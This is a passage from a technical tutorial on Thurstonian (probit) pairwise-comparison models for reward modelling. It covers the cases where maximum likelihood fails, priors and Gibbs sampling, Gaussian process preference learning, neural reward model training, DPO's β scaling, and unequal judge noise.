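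But the claim isn't true in general. Suppose A also beats B in all 20 comparisons, so that A never loses. Every increase in A's reward then makes the data more likely. Once A is 3 above B, raising its reward to infinity would add only about 0.04 to the log-likelihood. The point where an optimiser stops therefore depends on its tolerance setting, and it may report a lead of 4 or 8 with no warning. Tsukida and Gupta's simulations with two options show the same failure, since the likelihood has no other terms to limit the lead when the only pair is unanimous.

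The maximum likelihood rewards are finite if and only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison with the other. Equivalently, in a graph with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten, one can follow arrows from any option to any other. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) proves this for a class of models that includes the Gaussian ones. It also distinguishes this condition from a weaker one, that the comparisons connect all the options, which guarantees only that the solution is unique if it exists.

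The result is much older for the Bradley-Terry model, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits the condition to a 1957 paper by Ford. Whether the condition holds depends on the comparison outcomes, so an experimenter can't check it in advance but can design the experiment to make failure less likely. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) identifies the two main risks as a wide spread of rewards and too few comparisons. For example, if A's true margin over both B and C is 2, A will win all 40 of its comparisons in about 40 per cent of experiments.

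The fitted gap between options can be infinite even when every option has won and lost at least once. For example, A and B might each beat the other sometimes, and so might C and D, while neither C nor D ever beats A or B. The fitted gap between the two pairs is then infinite. A standard graph routine for finding strongly connected components detects this in a fraction of a second and is worth running before every fit.

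### Half counts and priors

The simplest remedy is to add a fraction of a loss to the unbeaten option's record. Tsukida and Gupta's formula replaces a result of 20–0 with 19.5–0.5, which makes the share 0.975 and the quantile 1.96. In the text, they describe the same fix as changing the share to 1 − 1/n, but with 20 comparisons that gives a share of 0.95 and a quantile of 1.64. Adding a quarter of a loss instead of half would give a quantile of 2.24. They acknowledge that no value is best in general.

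The other common remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes which rewards are plausible before anyone sees the data. If the prior for each reward is a standard normal distribution, the analyst maximises

ℓ − (rA² + rB² + rC²)/2

subject to the rewards summing to zero. The penalty grows without limit as a reward moves away from zero, so the solution is always finite, and the problem stays convex. The table compares the remedies on the original data and on the data in which A wins all 40 of its comparisons.

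| Fit | Original, A–B | Original, B–C | A unbeaten, A–B | A unbeaten, B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, half counts | 0.611 | 0.340 | 1.88 | 0.17 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.605 | 0.327 | infinite | 0.25 |
| Maximum likelihood, half counts | 0.605 | 0.327 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 1 | 0.585 | 0.317 | 2.09 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 2 | 0.600 | 0.325 | 2.57 | 0.25 |

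On the original data the prior shrinks the gaps by about 3 per cent, far less than their standard errors. When A is unbeaten, the data show that its lead is large, but whether the estimate is 1.85 or 2.57 depends mostly on the remedy, so the analyst should report which one she used.

Researchers disagree about the Gaussian prior. Tsukida and Gupta recommend it when the true rewards are at least one standard deviation apart, because it did consistently well in their simulations with ten options and 25 judges per pair. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* tested the same prior on five evenly spaced options and found that it narrowed the confidence intervals but made the scores much less accurate. The results may differ partly because the studies place zero differently. Tsukida and Gupta centre the rewards on zero, as the prior does. The guide fixes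 the first option at zero and places all the others above it, so a prior centred on zero would pull their scores down towards the first option's. In the three-answer example, fixing C at zero, with the same prior on A and B, reduces the gap between B and C to 0.28, compared with 0.32 when the rewards sum to zero. An analyst who uses this kind of prior should therefore centre the rewards first.

The guide proposes a prior on distances instead. Each pair's results give a likelihood curve over the possible distances between the two options. The prior averages these curves over all the pairs and favours distances that score highly in the average. For a unanimous pair, the curve comes from the nearest result that isn't unanimous. The guide motivates this with 1,000 simulated experiments in which the better of two neighbouring options had a 91 per cent chance of winning each comparison. Plain maximum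 likelihood overestimated the distances on average, because occasional unanimous results pushed options much too far apart. Deleting the unanimous pairs led to underestimates. The distance prior removed most of the bias, and it helped most when there were few judges.

Cattelan mentions two further methods: penalizing the likelihood and using Firth's general method for reducing bias. The analyst can also limit rewards to a fixed range. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) notes that a solution then always exists, even when the comparisons are not connected. But an unbeaten option's reward will equal the upper limit, which the analyst chose.

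### Sampling the hidden values

A prior also lets us compute a full posterior instead of a single best value. The posterior has no simple formula, because the product of a Gaussian prior and many factors of Φ isn't a standard distribution. *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data* (Albert and Chib, 1993) handles this with a method called data augmentation. If we knew the noisy difference that the judge perceived in each comparison, and not just its sign, fitting the rewards would be ordinary linear regression. The method therefore treats the perceived differences as additional unknowns and alternates between two steps.

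1. Given the current rewards, draw a perceived difference for every comparison from a normal distribution centred on the reward difference, with a standard deviation of 1. Keep only draws that agree with the judge's choice.
2. Given those differences, draw new rewards from the Gaussian distribution that linear regression gives.

This is Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn while holding the others fixed. After many rounds, the drawn rewards follow the posterior.

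In the three-answer example, suppose the current rewards are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, so A leads B by 0.6. The draws of A's perceived lead over B must be positive in the 14 comparisons that A won, where they average 1.06, and negative in the six that B won, where they average −0.62. With a standard normal prior on each reward, A's new reward is centred on the sum of its perceived leads in all 40 of its comparisons, divided by 61. The divisor is 60, for three options with 20 comparisons per pair, plus 1 for the prior. The sum averages about 30.3, so the new reward is centred on roughly 0.50, and the sampler stays in this region.

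Successive draws resemble each other, so the sampler needs more rounds than the number of independent draws required. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (Ascolani and Zanella, 2025) proves an upper limit on the number of rounds that is proportional to a certain factor. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, this factor is 2 plus the product of the number of options, the comparisons per pair and the prior variance. It is 62 in the example, and rises to 242 if the prior's standard deviation is 2. More data and weaker priors can therefore slow the sampler down. *Fast Mixing of Data Augmentation Algorithms* (2024) gave the first limits of this kind that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, including for very unbalanced answers.

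Both results are worst cases, and sampling is much more efficient with balanced data. With a weak prior and a single pair, the correlation between successive draws of the gap is roughly one minus the information per comparison. For an evenly matched pair, the correlation is 0.36, so about two draws give as much information as one independent draw. For a pair with a margin of 3, it is 0.985, and matching one independent draw takes about 130 draws.

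The sampler needs only a small change to handle rankings. If a judge ranks A above B above C, it draws her perceived value of each answer separately, keeping A's above B's and B's above C's. It then draws the rewards as before. Yao and Böckenholt, who introduced this method for rankings in 1999, added a third step that draws the variances and correlations of the noise. Before then, researchers rarely fitted Thurstonian models to rankings of more than four options, because the likelihood requires an integral with almost as many dimensions as there are options.

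Splitting each ranking into pairs avoids both the integral and the sampler. Zhao and Xia show that, with Gaussian noise, this method converges to the right rewards as the number of rankings grows only if the analyst uses every pair in each ranking and weights them equally. Using only adjacent options, for instance, would select pairs whose perceived values happened to be close. The pairs from one ranking aren't independent, so they give a corrected formula for the standard errors.

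### When the full posterior is worth having

Sampling adds little for the original 60 comparisons because the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the fitted rewards. The standard errors already give the chance that C is better than B.

The posterior's shape matters more when the results are lopsided. Suppose there are only two answers, A beats B in all 20 comparisons, and each reward has a standard normal prior. The most probable gap is 2.04, and a symmetric interval based on the curvature at that point runs from 0.8 to 3.2. But the posterior has a long upper tail, because the data rule out small gaps but barely constrain large ones. Its mean is 2.30, and its middle 95 per cent runs from 1.1 to 3.9. Tsukida and Gupta also considered using the mean as the estimate. In their simulations with two options, the mean did better than maximum likelihood with a prior when the true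 gap was large, but could do worse when the gap was small.

A full posterior also helps answer questions about many options at once. A developer with ten candidate answers may want to know how likely each is to be the best, which depends on the nine correlated gaps between its score and the others. With posterior draws, she only has to count how often each answer comes first. If two answers each come first in 45 per cent of the draws, she can rule out most of the others but still can't choose between those two.

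## Fitting a reward function that generalises to new options

The fits so far give one score to each option on a fixed list. They can't score a new option, and a chatbot's next answer is nearly always new. To score new options, the analyst has to make the reward a function of properties that old and new options both have, such as length, accuracy or wording.

### Linear rewards

The simplest such function is a weighted sum of features. If A has features xA and B has features xB, their rewards are w·xA and w·xB, and with s = 1

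P(A over B) = Φ(w·(xA − xB)).

This is a probit regression on the feature differences. Suppose the features of an answer are its number of factual errors and its length. When two answers are equally long, judges choose the one with one fewer error 84 per cent of the time. When they have equally many errors, judges choose the one that is 100 words longer 60 per cent of the time. The weights are then −0.99 per error and 0.25 per hundred words. An answer with one more error and 200 more words than the other has a margin of −0.49, so the model predicts that judges will choose it 31 per cent of the time, even if no judge has seen such a pair.

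Anything the two options have in common cancels in the difference between their rewards. The difficulty of the question, for example, can't affect the predicted choice unless the analyst multiplies it by a feature of the answer. A constant added to every reward also cancels, so the regression has no intercept.

If the analyst adds an intercept c anyway, the first of two options with identical features wins with probability Φ(c) instead of one half. This makes sense if "first" means the option the judge saw first, since c is then the order bonus b from the section on collecting comparisons. If "first" only means the first column of the file, a non-zero c suggests that column order helps predict the winner, perhaps because someone always put the newer chatbot's answer in that column. Many preference datasets list the chosen answer first in every row, so an infinite intercept fits them perfectly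 without using the features.

A linear reward changes at a constant rate with each feature. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of Alice, who compares home temperatures and prefers 20 degrees to both 10 and 25. No linear function of temperature fits these choices. Adding a squared temperature term would fix this example, but with many features an analyst rarely knows which nonlinear terms to add.

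### A prior over functions

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid choosing a formula for the reward. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of options are jointly normal. Every reward has mean zero before there are any data, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two options. Their simplest kernel is

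k(x, x′) = exp(−κd²/2),

where d is the distance between the two options' features and κ sets how quickly the correlation fades. With κ = 1/9 and temperatures in degrees, the correlation between the rewards is 0.95 for 20 and 21 degrees, 0.80 for 20 and 22, and only 0.004 for 20 and 10. A choice that involves 20 degrees is therefore informative about 21 as well, but on its own it reveals almost nothing about 10.

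The linear reward is a special case. If the weights have independent standard normal priors, the covariance between the rewards of two options with feature vectors x and x′ is x·x′. Using this covariance as the kernel gives a Bayesian version of the linear probit model.

The likelihood is that of Case V. The vector f contains the rewards at the n options in the data, and the n-by-n matrix K contains their prior covariances. For comparison i, uᵢ is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, divided by s = √2·σ. The posterior density of f is proportional to its prior density times the product of Φ(uᵢ) over all comparisons.

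### The most probable rewards

Taking minus the logarithm of the posterior and dropping constants gives

S(f) = −Σ log Φ(ui) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

The first term is the usual loss. The second is large for functions that are improbable under the prior, such as one that gives very different rewards to 20 and 21 degrees. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so Newton's method can find its minimum, f̂.

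Each comparison pushes the chosen option's reward up and the rejected one's down by q(ui)/s, where q(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u). Let ai be the sum of these pushes on option i. At the minimum, the reward of any option x, old or new, is Σ k(x, xi)ai. An option therefore gets a high reward if it resembles options that won more often than their rewards predicted.

The Laplace approximation replaces the single best function f̂ with a normal distribution centred on it. This distribution approximates the posterior because S is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The covariance is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each comparison adds q(u)(u + q(u))/s² to the diagonal entries of Λ for its two options and subtracts the same amount from the two off-diagonal entries that pair them.

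For a new pair of options, let k* be the matrix of prior covariances between the old options and the new ones, and K* the prior covariance matrix of the new pair. The predicted rewards have mean k*ᵀK⁻¹f̂ and covariance K* − k*ᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹k*. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so Λ has a zero eigenvalue and can't be inverted to compute this covariance. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober et al., 2026) adds a small number to the diagonal of Λ. One can also replace (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ with Λ(I + KΛ)⁻¹, which is the same matrix when Λ is invertible and still works when it isn't.

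### Predicting a choice

Let m be the difference between the two predicted means, and v the posterior variance of the difference, which is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The judge perceives the true difference plus noise with variance s². Both parts are normal and independent, so their variances add, and

P(A over B) = Φ(m/√(s² + v)).

Suppose m = 1 and s = 1. If the analyst knows the rewards exactly, v is 0 and A wins with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. B's 16 per cent chance comes entirely from the judge's inconsistency, so more data would not reduce it. If v is 3, A wins with probability Φ(1/2) = 0.69. Most of the uncertainty is then about the rewards, and further comparisons would remove that part.

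Suppose Alice has chosen 20 degrees over 10 in eight of ten comparisons. Using s = 1 and the kernel above, the analyst wants to predict three comparisons, two of which involve temperatures that Alice has never tried.

| Comparison | m | v | First option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees against 10 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 76% |
| 22 degrees against 10 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 71% |
| 35 degrees against 10 | 0.38 | 1.55 | 59% |

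The model's estimate at 22 degrees is based mostly on the data at 20 and is less certain. At 35 degrees there is no nearby data to use. The model still predicts that Alice would probably prefer 35 to 10, because 10 did poorly in past comparisons and the prior assigns an average reward to untried temperatures. An analyst who knows that nobody heats a home to 35 degrees has to build that into the prior or ask Alice about it.

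### Choosing the kernel and the noise

Chu and Ghahramani choose κ and σ by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of all the observed choices averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation to the evidence is exp(−S(f̂))/√det(I + KΛ). The numerator is larger when the rewards fit the choices well, and the denominator is larger when the prior allows many functions that the data rule out. They recommend running the search from several starting values and keeping the result with the highest evidence.

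The unit of reward is arbitrary here too. Chu and Ghahramani set the prior variance to 1 and fit σ, while Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, set s to 1 and fit the prior variance.

Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five standard regression datasets by turning differences in the target value into preferences. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs and tested on 20,000. The method got 12 to 18 per cent of the test pairs wrong, and did significantly better than a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes) on three of the five datasets. With 500 pairs of computers, for example, its error rate was 12.1 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for the support vector machine. Giving each feature its own κ cut the error on Boston house prices from 12.9 to 10.4 per cent, but raised it from 14.4 to 16.6 per cent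 on a chemical dataset with 27 features and only 100 pairs. These results are evidence that the method generalises to new pairs, but they don't test whether people's inconsistencies are Gaussian, because the preferences came from recorded numbers.

### Better approximations than Laplace's

The Laplace approximation is symmetric and centred on the peak, so it misses the long tail that the true posterior has after lopsided results. Expectation propagation also fits a Gaussian, but it aims to match the posterior's mean and variance. It replaces each factor Φ(ui) with a Gaussian factor. It then adjusts these Gaussian factors one at a time so that the overall mean and variance match what the true factor would give, and repeats this until the factors stop changing.

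These can be checked against an exact answer when the prior variance of the gap between A and B is 1 and s is also 1. The prior then makes every value of A's win probability equally likely, so after w wins in n comparisons, A wins the next one with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2).

| Method | After 1 win in 1 | After 20 wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 66.7% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and variance | 66.8% | 95.3% |
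| Laplace | 65.3% | 94.3% |

The Laplace approximation is off by only about one percentage point here, though after 20 wins it puts the chance of an upset at 1 in 18 when the correct figure is 1 in 22. This is close to the easiest case, since there is only one gap to estimate. Benavoli and Azzimonti, citing Takeno and colleagues, report that both kinds of Gaussian approximation are less accurate than sampling from the exact posterior.

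That posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which is a Gaussian process with extra parameters for asymmetry. To sample from it, let W be a matrix with one row per comparison, where each row has 1 for the chosen option, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. With s = 1, drawing each sample takes two steps.

1. Draw the perceived differences in all m comparisons together, from a normal distribution with covariance WKWᵀ + I, keeping every difference on the side that agrees with the choice.
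2. Draw the rewards given those differences, which is ordinary Gaussian regression.

The Gibbs sampler in the previous section also treats the perceived differences as unknowns, but it draws them given the current rewards, so it has to alternate between drawing differences and drawing rewards. Here the first step averages over the rewards, which removes the need to alternate. The drawback is that this step requires a constrained draw in as many dimensions as there are comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti do this with a form of slice sampling that never discards a proposal.

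The logistic link has no such closed form. Simpson and Gurevych choose Φ because averaging it over a Gaussian posterior gives the prediction formula above exactly, whereas the logistic function would need one more approximation.

Benavoli and Azzimonti also point out that multiplying the Φ(ui) together is wrong when a judge reuses one impression of A against both B and C. If all three rewards are equal, A beats both with probability 1/3, but the product gives 1/4. They fix this by treating the noise on each option as an unknown, which adds one variable per option.

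### Cost, and two uses from 2026

Fitting n options takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², so doubling the number of options makes fitting take eight times as long. With 100,000 options, the matrix K alone takes up 80 gigabytes. The number of comparisons affects the fitting time much less. When Chu and Ghahramani ranked 201 documents, the time per fit hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 pairs, while the support vector machine's fitting time grew slightly faster than the square of the number of pairs.

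When each option appears in only one comparison, as in a typical reward-modelling dataset, working with the gaps directly takes less computation. The rewards are jointly normal, so the gaps are too, and the prior covariance between the gaps A − B and C − D is k(A, C) + k(B, D) − k(A, D) − k(B, C). Houlsby and colleagues called this the preference kernel. The covariance matrix then has one row per comparison, half as many as there are options, and the fit is about eight times faster. Larger datasets need a different method. Simpson and Gurevych use stochastic variational inference, which improves a Gaussian approximation using a small random batch of comparisons at a time, so the time per step doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. They applied it to thousands of users and items.

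*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) preferred the Laplace approximation for its simplicity, and researchers still use it for small problems. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, use it to help a person choose a language model. The user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one. Each choice updates a Gaussian process over the models. Because similar models have correlated rewards, the update also changes the scores of models the user hasn't tried. The program favours models whose predicted reward has a high mean or is still uncertain.

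Nguyen and colleagues also allow for several hidden objectives, such as low cost or thoroughness, each with its own reward function. Suppose two objectives each start with a probability of 0.5. If the user makes a choice that had a probability of 0.8 under the first objective and 0.4 under the second, the first objective's probability rises to 0.67. A Gaussian process suits a problem like this well because there are few options, few answers from each user, and a need to know how uncertain the scores are.

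Menn and colleagues use the same model to tune controllers with many settings. They want to know in advance how much a comparison would reduce their uncertainty. This is simple in ordinary Gaussian regression because the reduction doesn't depend on the measured value, but with choices it depends on which option wins. When s = 1 and A leads by 1, a win for A adds 0.37 to the precision (the reciprocal of the variance) of the gap, and a win for B adds 0.80. Menn and colleagues therefore average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here the average is 0.44, the information per comparison that the experimenter's table listed for u = 1.

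### Neural reward models

The useful features of text are hard to write down, so developers let a neural network learn them. The network is usually a language model whose last layer outputs the reward. It scores the two answers separately with the same weights, and training minimises −log Φ(u), where u is the margin in favour of the chosen answer.

Using the same weights for both answers guarantees that swapping the answers reverses the prediction, and that the rewards never rank A over B, B over C and C over A. A network that takes both answers as input together and predicts the winner has neither guarantee. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that such models need a lot of data to learn consistent rankings, though they can represent judges whose preferences are cyclic.

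This example shows one training step for the last layer only. Suppose the earlier layers turn the chosen answer into the numbers (1, 2) and the rejected one into (2, 1), and the last layer has weights 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are then 0.5 and 0.7, so the network wrongly ranks the rejected answer higher. With s = 1, u is −0.2, Φ(u) is 0.42 and the loss is 0.87. The push q(u) is 0.93. The difference between the two sets of numbers is (−1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move by 0.093 times this difference, to 0.207 and 0.193. The rewards become 0.593 and 0.607, and the loss falls to 0.70. In a real step, the earlier layers change too, and the update averages over a batch of pairs.

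The zero of the scale is still arbitrary, and if judges only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own zero. The data then can't show whether a poem with a reward of 2 is better than a recipe with a reward of 1. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, remove the ambiguity by making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero.

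### Computing log Φ

The earlier warning about computing Φ first and then taking its logarithm matters most here, since one infinite loss ruins a whole batch. Replacing any Φ(u) below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷, a common quick fix, causes a worse but less visible problem. The loss is finite, but it is flat for u below about −5.2, so the pairs that the network gets most badly wrong have no influence on training.

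A stable routine works with the logarithm throughout. For u below about −5,

log Φ(u) ≈ −u²/2 − log(−u) − ½ log(2π) + log(1 − 1/u² + 3/u⁴)

is accurate to within 0.001. At u = −10 it gives −53.23, and the push is 10.1. SciPy and PyTorch both provide a function for this called log_ndtr. The subtraction that produces u also needs enough precision. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a small difference between two rewards near 10 can vanish. Converting the rewards to 32 bits after they leave the network doesn't recover it. The last layer itself has to run at the higher precision.

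### Soft labels

When several judges compare the same pair, the share p who chose A can serve as a soft label. The loss becomes

−p log Φ(u) − (1 − p) log Φ(−u),

which is the average of the judges' separate losses. It is smallest where Φ(u) = p, so a share of 76 per cent pulls the margin towards 0.71. At u = 0 the push is 0.41, about half that of a single winner.

The share of judges who chose A doesn't show how many judges there were. Three judges out of four and 75 out of 100 give the same label, though the second is much stronger evidence. Multiplying each pair's loss by its number of judges restores the likelihood. If all three of three judges chose A, p is 1 and the margin has no finite target. The half counts from the previous section help by changing p to 0.83.

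*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* lists another way to use the share p, which Furuta and colleagues proposed for training language models. They multiply the margin by 2p − 1 inside the logistic loss, so an evenly split pair has no effect, whereas the averaged loss pulls the pair's two rewards together. At a share of 76 per cent, their version keeps raising the margin however large it already is, so the fitted probability needn't match the share.

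### Error bounds for deep reward models

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the rewards a deep network learns from N comparisons, for both the Gaussian and logistic links. If the input has d dimensions and the true reward has smoothness k (roughly, how many derivatives it has), the squared error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−k/(d+2k)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

They also bound the regret, the reward a user loses by getting the answer with the highest fitted reward instead of the truly best one. Without further assumptions, the regret shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of the squared error. If the best answer nearly always beats its rivals by a clear margin, the regret can shrink as fast as the squared error itself, because small errors in the rewards then rarely change which answer comes first.

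With ten input dimensions and k = 2, the bound on the squared error shrinks like N^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many comparisons. Halving the bound on regret also takes 128 times as many if there is a clear margin, but about two million times as many if there isn't. Text has far more than ten dimensions, and at a thousand the bound is useless unless the reward depends on only a few of them.

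The bound's constant also grows with the range of the rewards, because it depends on the largest possible loss divided by the smallest curvature of the loss. For the Gaussian link, this ratio is about 5 if margins stay within 1 and about 500 if they can reach 3, because pairs with large margins carry little information. The proof assumes that the link is correct and that judges compare a fixed set of answers often enough to connect them all. Most language datasets don't meet the second assumption, because each answer appears only once.

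The same paper's simulations are more encouraging. Luo and colleagues generated 16,384 comparisons with ten input dimensions from each link function and trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, whereas the theorem's recipe would call for more than 40,000 layers with k = 2. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they were large enough to fit the noise, but a wide range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. In a second experiment, they replaced the choice probabilities of 10 to 80 per cent of the training pairs with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose with the share they replaced. The theory is best read as showing which conditions help, such as clear preferences and connected comparisons, and a developer can't use it to work out how much data to buy.

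### From rewards to a policy

The last step of RLHF trains the policy, the model that produces the answers, against the fitted reward. The penalty λ keeps it close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. For one prompt, the policy maximises

average of r − λ × average of log(π/π₀),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to an answer, and both averages are over answers drawn from the policy. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise.

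To find the best policy, define π* as π₀ exp(r/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Then r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

λ log Z − λ × average of log(π/π*).

The first term is fixed and the second is minus λ times the divergence from π*, so the best choice is π = π*. This gives the factor exp(r/λ) quoted earlier, whose exponent depends on the unit of r.

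Suppose judges prefer A to B 76 per cent of the time, λ is 0.1, and the reference policy produces B 10,000 times as often as A.

| Convention | Reward gap | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.00 | 22,000 | 69% |
| Gaussian, s = 1 | 0.71 | 1,200 | 11% |
| Logistic | 1.15 | 103,000 | 91% |

The shares are calculated over A and B only. All three fits describe the same choices equally well, but one of the policies nearly always answers with B and another with A. Rescaling λ to 0.071 for the second fit and 0.115 for the third would make their policies match the first. A λ copied from another project therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the noise convention used with it. Some training code first divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of the convention but makes λ depend on how varied the sampled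 answers are.

At λ = 0.1 the policy also produces A far more often than the judges prefer it. If the reference produced A and B equally often and s = 1, the policy would produce A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and matching the judges' 76 per cent would take λ = 0.61. A small λ also magnifies errors in the rewards. The 60 comparisons in the previous section left a standard error of about 0.25 on each gap, and at λ = 0.1 an error of that size multiplies the odds by exp(2.5), or about 12.

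### Fitting the policy directly

The same algebra lets a developer skip the reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract, and

rA − rB = λΔ,

where Δ is log(πA/πB) − log(π₀A/π₀B), the policy's log-probability gap relative to the reference. Putting this into the Thurstonian formula gives a choice probability of Φ(λΔ/s) = Φ(βΔ), with β = λ/s, and the developer trains the policy itself by minimising −log Φ(βΔ) over the comparisons. This is the Gaussian version of DPO.

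The choices can't determine λ and s separately, since doubling both leaves β, and therefore the trained policy, unchanged. With λ = 0.1 and s = 1, a share of 76 per cent gives βΔ = 0.71 and Δ = 7.1, which multiplies the odds by 1,200, as in the table. With the logistic loss and β = 0.1, the target for Δ is 11.5. A developer who replaces the logistic function with Φ and keeps the same β will get a policy that stays closer to the reference. Dividing β by about 1.7 before comparing the two losses roughly corrects for this.

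These targets exist only if each answer in a pair sometimes wins. Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the loss −log Φ(βΔ) keeps falling as Δ grows, as it does for an unbeaten option. In practice, Δ stops growing because training ends or because other pairs affect the same weights. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* includes an alternative called IPO, which replaces the loss with (Δ − 1/(2β))². Even with a single label, this loss has its minimum at Δ = 5 when β is 0.1.

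### What β does to training

Ivan Kruzhilov's *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that a smaller β does not always let the policy move further from the reference policy, because β also multiplies the gradient. Developers usually expect it to, since they treat β as the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. The derivative of −log Φ(βΔ) with respect to Δ is −βq(βΔ). At the start of training Δ is zero, so the gradient is −0.80β with the Gaussian link and −0.5β with the logistic one. Halving β therefore halves the first steps, and if β is small enough, the policy barely moves before training ends.

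In his experiments, he trained a four-billion-parameter language model on the logistic loss, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, and measured its final divergence from the reference. The divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, as the usual reading predicts. Below β = 0.002 the pattern reversed, and at the smallest values the policy stayed close to where it began. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range.

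Adam, the optimiser most developers use, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which mostly cancels the factor of β. Developers are unlikely to notice the problem at ordinary values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2. In Kruzhilov's runs with this kind of optimiser, it appeared only when β was around 0.00001 or less.

A second consequence is that losses at different values of β aren't comparable, so choosing β by the lowest validation loss is a mistake. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a policy with half the β and twice the Δ has the same loss, although it has moved much further from the reference. In one pair of runs, with β at 0.01 and 0.02 and learning rates chosen to compensate, the validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy had diverged about three times as far from the reference. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model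 judges the answers, differed by about 14 percentage points.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant. The Gaussian version is −log(2Φ(βΔ))/β, whose gradient is −q(βΔ) and starts at −0.80 for any β. The rescaled loss has its minimum in the same place as the original, so using it doesn't guarantee a better policy than a well-tuned run with the original loss. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the old learning rate by β reproduces the same steps. At β = 0.1, keeping the old learning rate makes the steps ten times too large.

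## Estimating noise that differs between options and judges

Every fit so far has used one noise level for all options and all judges. Suppose three drafts of an apology to a flatmate have rewards of 1 for A, 0 for D and −1 for C. A and C are plain, and judges perceive each with a noise of 0.5. D is a joke, which people love or hate depending on their mood, so its noise is 2. Judges then choose A over D 69 per cent of the time, D over C 69 per cent of the time and A over C 99.8 per cent of the time. A Case V fit can't reproduce all three shares, because with equal noise the first two imply that A beats C only 83 per cent of the time.

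The large noise pulls all of D's shares towards 50 per cent, so D wins more often than it should against good drafts and less often against bad ones. Estimating a separate noise for each option would correct the reward gaps. A developer could also see from the estimates that D divides opinion, which a single reward can't show.

### What comparisons reveal about the noise

The three shares show that the noises are unequal, but not how large each one is. With D's noise still at 2, the same shares would arise if A had no noise, C had a noise of 0.71, and the rewards were slightly different. A model of n options has n rewards and n noises, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, which leaves 2n − 2 free parameters. Judges can supply at most n(n − 1)/2 shares, one per pair. Three options give three shares for four parameters, and four options give six shares for six parameters, so four is the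 smallest number of options that could be enough, even if the noises are independent.

Even with enough equations, the noises can remain undetermined. For example, if all the rewards are equal, every share is 50 per cent whatever the noises are. A less obvious failure occurs when the noises are close to equal, as in the two sets of parameters below.

| Option | Reward, equal noise | Noise | Reward, rising noise | Noise |
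|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.98 | 0.95 |

In the version on the right, option 5 has three times the noise of option 1, but no choice share differs between the two versions by more than 0.8 percentage points. An experimenter would need about 18,000 comparisons of each of the ten pairs to choose between just these two versions with a 5 per cent risk of error.

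The reason is that changes in the spacing of the rewards can offset changes in the noise. Suppose s = 1 for every pair, and let c be a small number. If we add cr² to each reward r and 2cr to each option's noise variance, the gap between options i and j is multiplied by 1 + c(ri + rj). The variance of the difference becomes 1 + 2c(ri + rj), so s is multiplied by almost the same factor, and the ratio of the gap to s hardly changes. This works for any number of options, so adding more doesn't remove the problem. Noise that rises or falls steadily with reward is hard to detect, while a single noisy option in the middle of the scale, like the joke, is much easier to spot.

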